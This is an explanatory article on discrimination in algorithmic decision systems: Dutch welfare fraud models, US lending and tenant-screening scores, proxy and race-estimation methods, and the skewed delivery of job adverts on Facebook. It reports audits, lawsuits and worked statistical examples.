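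Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment are still waiting. In September 2026, the foundation that handles many of their claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The state's liability may also grow. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. Members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

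### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam has about 30,000 residents on welfare. From 2017 it ranked them each year with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture, and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores since 2018 and stopped the benefits of hundreds.

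Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent almost two years requesting the model, and Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over such a system. The city refused to release the training data but had accidentally left it in the code of a file of charts. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how this let the journalists run the model themselves.

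The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships, financial problems, and caseworkers' opinions of a person, even comments on physical appearance. About 20 inputs concerned language, such as which language a person spoke and whether they had passed the Dutch test that welfare recipients must take. The model combined 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions about a person. Each new tree corrected errors made by the earlier ones.

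The journalists tested each input in two ways. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as the men and women in the training data. Then they made copies of the data that differed only in the input being tested, such as one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and scored both. This paired test scores every person both ways, which separates the effect of an input from the effects of other characteristics that tend to accompany it.

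Parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists changed everyone's record to show one child and left everything else the same, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the excess came from other facts associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. By contrast, other inputs partly offset the effect of sex. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the sex in the records produced a gap of nearly 0.02. When only sex differed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

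Language had a stronger effect. The model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as the same people with good Dutch. Poor Dutch is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, but people of non-Western background make up 51% of those on municipal benefits nationally, compared with 9% for people of other foreign backgrounds. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin. The effects also added up. When the journalists turned everyone in the data into a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they turned everyone into a single Dutch man.

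Braun and colleagues did not have the labels, so they could not check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. But the training data give good reason to doubt what the model had learned. Age was by far its most important input, and young people scored highest, yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880, so the pattern could easily be spurious. Some of the other training examples came from anonymous tips and campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

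The model was also not very accurate. In the city's own evaluation, it was 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases. If the 50% improvement refers to the share of investigations that find something, the model's share would be about 32%, and about two-thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. According to a story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, the city suspended the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city told the journalists that it had changed the inputs four times and still found bias, and it acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant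 background.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these dangers when it developed Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications should be investigated. The city spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the project, consulted academics and asked welfare recipients for their views, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems with a larger share of them, and choose them more fairly than its caseworkers did.

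Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city's model, Smart Check, worked. It had 15 inputs, none of them sex, nationality or ethnic background, and its designers chose a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The model was trained to predict whether caseworkers had considered past applications worth investigating, a label the city admitted was open to interpretation.

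Before deploying the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants. Although nationality was not one of its inputs, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

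The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the measure:

| Measure, first version of the model | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Foreigners fare worse than Dutch citizens on the first three measures, but Dutch citizens fare worse on the last, because a flag against one of them is more likely to be a mistake. Amsterdam decided to equalize the share of each group wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly on both groups.

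### Why fairness measures conflict

A dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, had made this problem famous. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both. Each side had picked a reasonable definition of fairness, and in 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why COMPAS could not satisfy both:

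false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−precision)/precision × (1−miss rate)

Here p is the share of a group that actually has the predicted trait, precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, and the miss rate is the share of people with the trait whom the model does not flag.

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with p at 0.2 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. In the first group, 200 people have the trait and the model finds 120 of them. Since half of its flags are wrong, it also flags 120 of the 800 people without the trait, or 15%. In the second group, it finds 60 of the 100 people with the trait and wrongly flags 60 of the other 900, or 6.7%. Flagged people are equally likely to have the trait in either group, and the model misses the same share of real cases, but an innocent person in the first group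 is more than twice as likely to face an investigation.

To equalize the false positive rates, the developer has to let precision or the miss rate differ. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between the groups at once, but it cannot close all of them unless the groups have the same p or the model makes no wrong flags. Lighthouse slightly overstates the conflict when it likens the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

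The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch citizens and 60% of the foreign applicants in Amsterdam needed investigating. Even with equal precision and equal miss rates, the false positive rate for foreigners would have been about 1.7 times that for Dutch citizens. But these values of p depend on investigators' judgement. If investigators were quicker to see a problem in a foreigner's file, part of the difference is itself bias, which cannot be detected with a formula that takes p as given.

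### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. The developers can count each Western applicant who needed investigating as 1.25 people and each of the others as 0.83, and do the reverse for the non-Western group. Each group then has a weighted total of 50 people who needed investigating and 50 who didn't, so inputs that correlate with nationality are less useful for predicting who needs investigating. The developers need to know the nationality of people in the training data, but not of new applicants.

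Reweighting worked on the old applications. The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But, as one would expect from the identity, the gap between Dutch citizens and others in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Reweighting also hurt full-time parents, whom it was not meant to affect. The first version of the model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and the difference was larger after reweighting.

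From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. In most cases the bias was the reverse of that in the first test. The city also investigated more people, and its investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the model.

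The model led to too many investigations because its cut-off suited the training data, where more than half of the past cases had needed investigating. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare, so that cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants, and a higher one would have fixed the problem.

Lighthouse found the reversed bias harder to explain. The weights corrected a pattern in old investigations, and they may have overcorrected for applicants in 2023 who differed from the people in those investigations. Three months of applications may also contain too few mistakes in each group to rule out chance. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse depended on totals that the city calculated. The city also could not reproduce all of its earlier results.

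### Caseworkers or models

Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men, and people with only Dutch nationality more often than foreigners. Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam argued in the government's algorithm register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, saw it as a chance to remove bias from the system, according to a story on the Pulitzer Center's website.

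The best argument for using a model is that it can be tested for bias. Amsterdam could run Smart Check on a year of old applications and measure its bias before it harmed anyone, and journalists could score every Rotterdam record twice, changing only the sex. The caseworkers who replace an abandoned model may also be biased, but testing them this way would take far more effort, and they might notice the test.

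A model that has learned caseworkers' bias applies it to everyone at once. Amsterdam's test before launch also failed to predict how the model would behave in use. Because the model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, nobody could measure whether the caseworkers would have been fairer.

Authorities can also choose people at random, as Rotterdam did for some of its checks. If a city investigates 5% of everyone, it investigates on average 5% of the innocent people in every group, so the false positive rates are equal. The miss rates are equal too, and only precision differs. However, random selection finds fewer problems per investigation. Judging by Rotterdam's own evaluation, replacing its model with random checks would have meant finding about a third fewer problems, which seems a modest loss for avoiding the effects of language, sex and parenthood on who gets investigated.

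### Dutch policy in 2026

The government set up the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal. In May 2026 the commission called for a halt to data-driven profiling to detect fraud and crime until safeguards are in place (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). It accepted that a halt would seriously affect government agencies' work, but said that citizens often do not know that an agency is profiling them or by what criteria.

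In its final report, the commission warned that selecting people by postcode, education or income easily introduces distinctions that the law prohibits, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. One of its examples was the student finance agency DUO, which used risk profiles from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to investigate over grants for living away from home. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* found that the system discriminated by race and socioeconomic position.

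The government has been reluctant to impose new duties on its agencies beyond those in the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems. The commission had developed a self-assessment to help public bodies look for discrimination in their own work, and parliament passed a motion asking that all public service providers use it. The home affairs minister ruled out making it compulsory, according to Dutch News' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026). In July the Dutch standards institute, NEN, published agreed methods for testing profiling algorithms for discrimination. They were developed by a broad group that included experts from government organizations, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026).

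## Zip code, income and schooling in lending and tenant screening

American lenders and landlords also rely on scores, and most don't know the race of the people they score. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) explains that US law generally forbids lenders to collect data on race outside mortgage lending. Disputes over the tenant-screening firm SafeRent, the student lender Earnest and the loan platform Upstart centered on inputs that don't include race. Of the three, only Upstart let outsiders test its model and publish the results.

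### How a score is built

The simplest credit score is a scorecard. Each input earns the applicant some points, and the total determines whether they get a loan and at what interest rate. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans worked this way. People chose its inputs and weights because they expected them to predict default.

Newer models learn the weights from past loans. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's model for more than three years, describes how it works in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021). The model estimates how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, using credit records and the application form, which includes education. A second program turns the estimate into an interest rate. If that rate exceeds every eligible partner bank's maximum, the applicant gets no offer.

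Income and credit history predict repayment because people with money to spare can get through a bad month without missing a payment. They also correlate with race, because Black and Hispanic households in the United States have lower incomes and less wealth on average. Zip code correlates with race because of residential segregation, and it predicts repayment because neighbours tend to have similar incomes and depend on the same local employers. The college someone attended reflects their family's means and predicts their earnings, and attending a historically Black college also indicates their likely race. Sandy and colleagues cite a study in which details such as the type of computer an applicant used predicted repayment better than traditional credit scores did, and each of those details correlated with race, sex or age.

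Income is the easiest of these inputs to defend because it describes the applicant's own ability to pay, while zip code and college mostly describe the applicant's neighbors and classmates.

### SafeRent and housing vouchers

SafeRent sells landlords reports on rental applicants. In 2022 two applicants, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued the company over the score in these reports. According to *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* (2022), a summary by NCLC, a consumer law group involved in the case, the plaintiffs alleged that the score was disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers, which are public subsidies that pay most of a tenant's rent.

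The dispute was about housing vouchers. Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says the score did not account for them, even though housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At that share, a tenant in a $1,600 apartment would pay $432 a month. A score that leaves out the other $1,168 probably overstates the landlord's risk, and landlords could not adjust the score. The tenant may still fail to pay the $432, however, and their credit history may help predict that.

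SafeRent argued that it wasn't liable because landlords made the final decision. The plaintiffs and the US Justice Department replied that the score still affected who got housing, and the judge let the main claims go ahead in July 2023, as Fortune (2024) and NCLC report. The parties then settled for $2.275 million, so no court ruled on whether the score discriminated or how large the gap was. The *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) covers voucher holders in Massachusetts who didn't get housing because of their score, with a separate class for those who are Black or Hispanic.

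Under the settlement, landlords who want a score for an applicant must certify that the applicant has no voucher. The restrictions last five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). They are meant to stop landlords from using the score on voucher holders, but they don't correct the score itself. How much this helps voucher holders depends on how landlords screen them instead.

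### Earnest and college default rates

Earnest's scorecard used each college's "Cohort Default Rate" until September 2017, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of a settlement announced in July 2025. This federal figure measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. Two nurses with the same salary, debts and payment record could get different interest rates because former students of one nurse's college had defaulted more often than those of the other's.

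The attorney general alleged that this input penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones in approvals and loan terms, but the settlement doesn't give the size of the gap. Regulators had known about the danger for years. In 2012, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied private student lenders' use of default rates, according to a review by Senator Warren's office.

Until June 2023, Earnest also refused all non-citizens without a green card (a permanent residence permit) before looking at their finances. The company wrote this rule itself, so it was not something a model learned from data. The attorney general alleged that the rule risked discriminating by national origin.

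Two other allegations help explain how such an input can do harm unnoticed. The first is that Earnest designed its next model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. Deleting an input from one model does not end its influence if a later model learns from decisions the input shaped. The second is that Earnest did not always give rejected applicants the true reason, as lenders must. Its staff allegedly picked reasons from a menu that at times lacked some of the educational inputs, and chose another reason when the true one was missing. Applicants therefore had little chance of finding out that such an input had counted against them.

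Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million. It agreed to stop using default rates and school rankings, drop the green-card rule and test its models for discrimination every year. The attorney general had alleged that Earnest failed to test them for disparate impact.

### What the monitor found at Upstart

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for Upstart loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let Relman Colfax test its model. Upstart denies all wrongdoing in the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

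By then it had already changed how the model used education. It now grouped colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' admission test scores, and it adjusted for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If graduates of one minority college earn $44,000, which is 10% above the average for such colleges, the model treats it like another college whose graduates earn $55,000. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its results don't measure how much the changes helped.

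The monitor compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness, because doing so could hide a gap that a different model would avoid. It treated an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to require a search for alternative models. The ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022, though the public reports omit the exact figures. No other group the monitor tested fell below that threshold. In a statement to National Mortgage News, Upstart called the disparities "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

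The monitor also looked for close proxies, meaning inputs that predict repayment only or largely because they correlate with a protected characteristic. It found none for race, national origin, sex or age. But it examined inputs one at a time and could not check how a model like Upstart's combines them internally.

### The argument over a less discriminatory alternative

To find an alternative, the monitor trained many versions of the model's core with different inputs and settings. Relman Colfax's third report on Upstart (2022) compares two of them with the existing model. "Error" here is Upstart's confidential measure of how far off a model's predictions are.

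| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better, at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which favours that model.

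The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It argued that an alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's would serve the business about as well, because the existing model's own error could easily differ by that much on another set of test data. Model 2 was also as good at identifying borrowers who would default. In a separate trial, another alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same years as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. That trial is weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitor had used some of the later loans when choosing which inputs to remove.

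Upstart objected that models should be compared on the same data. Suppose the existing model's errors on three sets of loans are 90, 100 and 110, and the alternative's are 95, 105 and 115. The alternative's average error of 105 is well within the existing model's range, but its error is 5 points higher on every set.

Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. But the monitor was asking whether such a small loss of accuracy matters, and a margin based on test uncertainty is poorly suited to answering that, because the margin shrinks as testing increases. The monitor estimated that 15 rounds of testing instead of five would have cut the margin from 10 points to about 5, leaving Model 2 barely within it.

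A more serious drawback of Upstart's standard is that developers tune the existing model to minimize this error, so nearly every alternative will look slightly worse, and a company that accepts no increase in error will rarely adopt one. It might have been more useful to debate the 3.6% fall in lenders' expected profit, which people can weigh against more loans for Black applicants, than 4.8 points of a confidential error measure that means little to anyone outside the company.

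Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so it never had to decide on Model 2. By the time of Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart had accepted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not the standard for acceptable accuracy. It planned to use its newest technique for reducing disparities mainly when ratios fell below 0.80, and it and the monitor still disagreed when the monitorship ended.

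### Car insurance by zip code

Car insurers use zip codes openly. In 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared quotes for the same safe driver with the average amount insurers paid out on claims in each zip code. In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10% more on average in minority zip codes than in white ones with similar payouts. Matching by payouts matters because insurers usually justify their prices by the cost of accidents in an area.

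The Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, contested the findings and said insurers don't collect information on customers' race. But an insurer can charge more in minority areas without knowing any customer's race. A stronger objection is that the payouts covered all drivers in a zip code while the quotes were for one safe driver, whose risk may not vary from place to place in the same way. Most states still let insurers set prices by zip code or a similar territory.

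### Guessing race from surname and address

To measure a racial gap among applicants whose race it doesn't know, a lender has to estimate their race. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from census figures on how people with a given surname identify, then updates them with the address:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black rise from even to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. Upstart's monitor would count the applicant as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The monitor did not test for gaps affecting Native American or multiracial applicants, because BISG is too unreliable for them.

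These guesses can make the differences between groups look smaller than they are. If two groups of equal size have approval rates of 80% and 20%, and the method assigns each person a 90% probability of belonging to their true group, the measured rates are 74% and 26%. The adverse impact ratio then appears to be 0.35 instead of 0.25. The measured gap may also be too wide if the method tends to mistake Black people in mostly white areas for white, and lenders approve those people more often than other Black applicants.

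A cruder approach uses only the racial make-up of each zip code. Sandy and colleagues applied it to the credit scores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina. They used the racial make-up of mortgage applicants as well as of residents, because people who seek credit may differ from their neighbours. In 1980 a federal court in Georgia found such evidence insufficient in a case against the oil company Amoco, whose credit scoring gave some Atlanta zip codes low ratings.

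### Two tests for proxies

Lenders often look for proxies by checking how strongly each input correlates with race or sex overall. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (November 2026), Sharma proposed looking instead for the part of an input that reveals the most about race or sex. Sharma works at Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

The test divides an input's values into bands and finds the group's share of the people in each band. It flags the input if the share in any band reaches

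T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of everyone in the data and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires. B says how many times the odds of belonging to the group must rise. With B = 10, a group that makes up half the population starts at odds of 1 to 1 and must reach 10 to 1, or 91%. A group of 3% starts at 3 to 97 and must reach 30 to 97, or 24%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder on small groups, since it would require B = 19 for the group of 50% and B ≈ 614 for the group of 3%.

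Overall correlation measures whether a group's share steadily rises or falls along an input, so it can miss small sets of people in which the group is concentrated. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of the population but 91% of one of the input's ten bands, and the correlation was only 0.02. In another, an input was positive for just 1% of people, 92% of whom belonged to the group. The correlation was 0.19 because the input didn't distinguish most of the group's members from everyone else, but a flexible model could still single out that 1%.

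Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes a different test, which checks whether an input still predicts default or early repayment among people in the same group. In Upstart's example, borrowers named James and Mary repay less often than those named Michael and Jessica, but only because they tend to be older. Among people of the same age, the names don't predict repayment, so they are a proxy for age.

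The two tests can disagree. In the two-zip-code example, members of A make up 80% of zip 1, which is below the 91% needed to fail Sharma's test with B = 10, so zip code passes. Upstart's test would flag zip code because it does not predict repayment within either group. Length of credit history could get the opposite results, since it can indicate that someone is old and still predict repayment among old people. The monitor found inputs like this in Upstart's model that were good at predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older, but did not class them as close proxies.

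The result of Sharma's test also depends heavily on B, which the lender chooses. With B = 3, the threshold for a group of 50% drops to 75%, and the test flags zip 1. Sharma suggests setting B by reference to inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which would make the standard only as strict as existing practice.

The test checks one input at a time, so it misses proxies formed by several inputs together. Each of the 101 small facts described earlier is true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other, so a person for whom it is true has a 60% chance of belonging to the first group, well short of 91%. All 101 facts pass, although together they identify the group almost perfectly. Sharma accepts this limit and recommends also checking for gaps in outcomes.

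The test is even weaker when race is guessed. In Sharma's example, the guessing method gives members of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else 10%, so a band in which the group's true share is 95% appears to have 86%. A lender can lower the threshold to compensate, but this doesn't work for zip code, because the guess is based partly on the address.

### Comparing the repairs

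The simplest repair is to drop the input, as Earnest agreed to do. But the model then loses any legitimate predictive information the input carried, and other inputs may act as proxies in its place.

A lender can instead keep part of the input. Many lenders treat every credit history longer than, say, ten years as ten years, so that the model cannot use it to tell a 50-year-old from a 70-year-old. Upstart does something similar and extended the practice after the monitor recommended it. Sharma generalizes the idea by training a second model to correct the suspect input based on the applicant's other inputs. The corrections spread the group's members more evenly across the input's values. In Californian census data, a low level of education helped reveal membership in one racial category, and dropping education lowered a model's AUC for predicting high income from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusted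 versions that revealed less about race kept between 51% and 89% of education's contribution. These experiments measured accuracy and how much the input revealed, so they don't show how far the adjustment would narrow a gap in approvals.

Pope and Sydnor's method of averaging the characteristic out at prediction is the most precise of these repairs when the lender knows everyone's group. A lender that has to guess race partly from addresses cannot separate the effects of race and zip code as well. If the guess depends on zip code alone, it adds no information beyond zip code, and the method cannot work. The method also requires using race in training, as Sharma's adjustment does, and Sharma notes that the legality of this is unsettled.

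Searching for an alternative model starts from the gap in outcomes, so it can reduce the effect of complex proxies without anyone having to identify them. The search also requires at least an estimate of each person's group, and someone must decide how much accuracy to give up. Lenders have little legal guidance on that decision. The monitor knew of no court ruling on a comparable case, and since 2025 federal agencies have been retreating from the disparate-impact rules that gave lenders a reason to search.

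## Job adverts on Facebook shown mostly to one sex

On Facebook, a model helps decide who sees a job advert, before any employer's software ranks the applicants. People who aren't shown the advert may never know the job exists. Researchers bought job adverts on Facebook and asked for them to be shown to both men and women, but some went almost entirely to one sex.

### How Facebook picks the viewers

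An advertiser supplies the text, picture and link, chooses an audience and sets a budget. The budget rarely stretches to the whole audience, so the platform has to choose among its members. Each time a user could see an advert, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

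total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

Facebook usually sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Platforms base this prediction on records of how users responded to earlier adverts.

Suppose an employer bids $1 a click on an advert for mechanics, and the model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women would click. Leaving ad quality aside, showing the advert is worth 3 cents if the viewer is a man and 2 cents if the viewer is a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 2.5 cents for everyone, the mechanics' advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. No woman sees it, even though women would have made up 40% of those who clicked if it had been shown to equal numbers of men and women. In practice, rival bids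 vary between auctions, so the result is usually a skew rather than total exclusion.

The bias comes from users' past behaviour, so it can arise even if nobody at Facebook or the garage has any view about women and engines. It can also sustain itself, because an advert shown mostly to men produces new data mostly about men. Users state their sex in their profiles, so the model may be able to use it directly, without a proxy. A racial skew has to arise through something else, such as users' interests, because they don't state their race.

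Advertising prices can also skew which sex sees an advert. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men at the lowest budgets and less than 45% men at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so a campaign with a small budget loses those auctions. Higher bids for women might also explain why, in an earlier field test by Lambrecht and Tucker, adverts for science and technology careers reached more men than women even though women were more likely to click.

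### The 2019 experiments

Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job, from lumberjack to lawyer, with links to real job listings. Each advert had five versions, one each showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman, and one showing no people. The team ran all the adverts at the same time for 24 hours, with the same budget strategy and audience, so competition from other advertisers affected them equally. Any difference in who saw them had to come from their content and how Facebook handled it.

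Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an advert, but not the viewers' race. To measure race, the researchers built their audience from North Carolina's public voter records, which record race. They uploaded only white voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from others. Facebook reports where viewers are, so the researchers could infer a viewer's race from their region. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not classify those viewers by race.

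The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashier jobs an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs an audience that was 75% Black. Housing adverts showed little skew by sex but a clear one by race: white users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses for sale. The researchers placed these adverts themselves, so the figures can't be generalised to all lumber or housing adverts on Facebook.

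In other tests, Ali and colleagues looked for the source of the skew. They ran one advert about bodybuilding, which went mostly to men, and another about cosmetics, which went mostly to women. After six and a half hours they swapped the pictures. Within an hour the proportions had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

They also made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the file still contained the image. When they targeted all American users, the invisible pictures chosen to appeal to men reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% men for those chosen to appeal to women. Viewers can't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would like them.

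### Jobs that need the same qualifications

The difference in who saw the lumberjack and cashier adverts might have a lawful explanation. US employment law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, and Facebook could argue that its model had shown the adverts to qualified people. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tried to rule out this explanation by advertising pairs of real vacancies. The two jobs in each pair required similar qualifications, but one was at an employer, or in an industry, with a much higher proportion of women.

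| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewellery shops |

Both adverts in a pair ran at the same time to the same audience, and anyone qualified for one job was about equally qualified for the other. A model that selected viewers by qualifications alone should have shown both adverts to the same mix of men and women. On Facebook, the mix differed in all nine comparisons. For example, women made up a larger share of the people shown the Instacart advert than of those shown the Domino's one. Differences in qualifications cannot explain this, so the result is much more useful to a regulator than the contrast between lumberjacks and cashiers.

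On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, and it was barely so, with a skew in the opposite direction from the one expected. These results are limited evidence of fairness. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the team inferred it from their county, and in one set of tests could not do so for 31% to 44% of the views. One test of driver adverts had about 450 classifiable views per advert, too few to distinguish a gap of less than roughly six percentage points from chance.

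Imana and colleagues had asked both platforms for people likely to apply, so Facebook could argue that the gaps came from following that request. When they instead asked Facebook to show the adverts to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job were still statistically significant. The advertiser's request therefore explains at most part of the skew.

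### Does the skew only reflect what people want?

Facebook says it aims to show people relevant adverts, and men may well be more interested in mechanics' jobs on average. The paired vacancies don't rule out a difference in interests, because equally qualified men and women may still differ in whether they would rather deliver pizza or groceries. The swapped pictures are somewhat stronger evidence against this explanation, since the audience reversed while click rates stayed about the same. But those rates cover only the people Facebook had selected, so its predictions may still have reflected real average differences in the wider audience.

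A better reply is that the auction can exclude interested women even if men are more likely to click on average. In the mechanics example, two women would click for every three men, yet the auction shows the advert to no women. People who never see a vacancy can't apply unless they hear of it some other way, and the model gets no clicks from them that would correct its prediction. Missing a cosmetics advert hardly matters, but missing a job advert can leave someone without a living. How often this happens is unknown, because these experiments measured who saw the adverts, not who applied or was hired.

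People who aren't shown a job advert have almost no way of finding out. Unlike a rejected tenant, who knows about the rejection, a woman who never sees the mechanics' advert just sees a different one. Ali and colleagues compare this with newspapers and television, where anyone can see adverts aimed at other people by buying the paper or watching the programme. Facebook users can't browse other people's adverts. They can remove some of the interests Facebook has listed for them, but not a prediction that they wouldn't want to work at a lumber yard.

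The employer may not notice either. It can see how many men and women saw its advert, but not their race. To know whether the advert's content had caused a skew, it would need a second advert for comparison. Outsiders have to buy adverts to make such comparisons. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on adverts, and the 2021 study cost nearly $5,000.

### The US settlement and Meta's repair

Facebook's first concessions came in 2019, when it settled several lawsuits by removing the options to target housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or zip code. Ali and colleagues warned that this could give Facebook's delivery system even more influence over who sees an advert, because broader audiences leave it more people to choose from.

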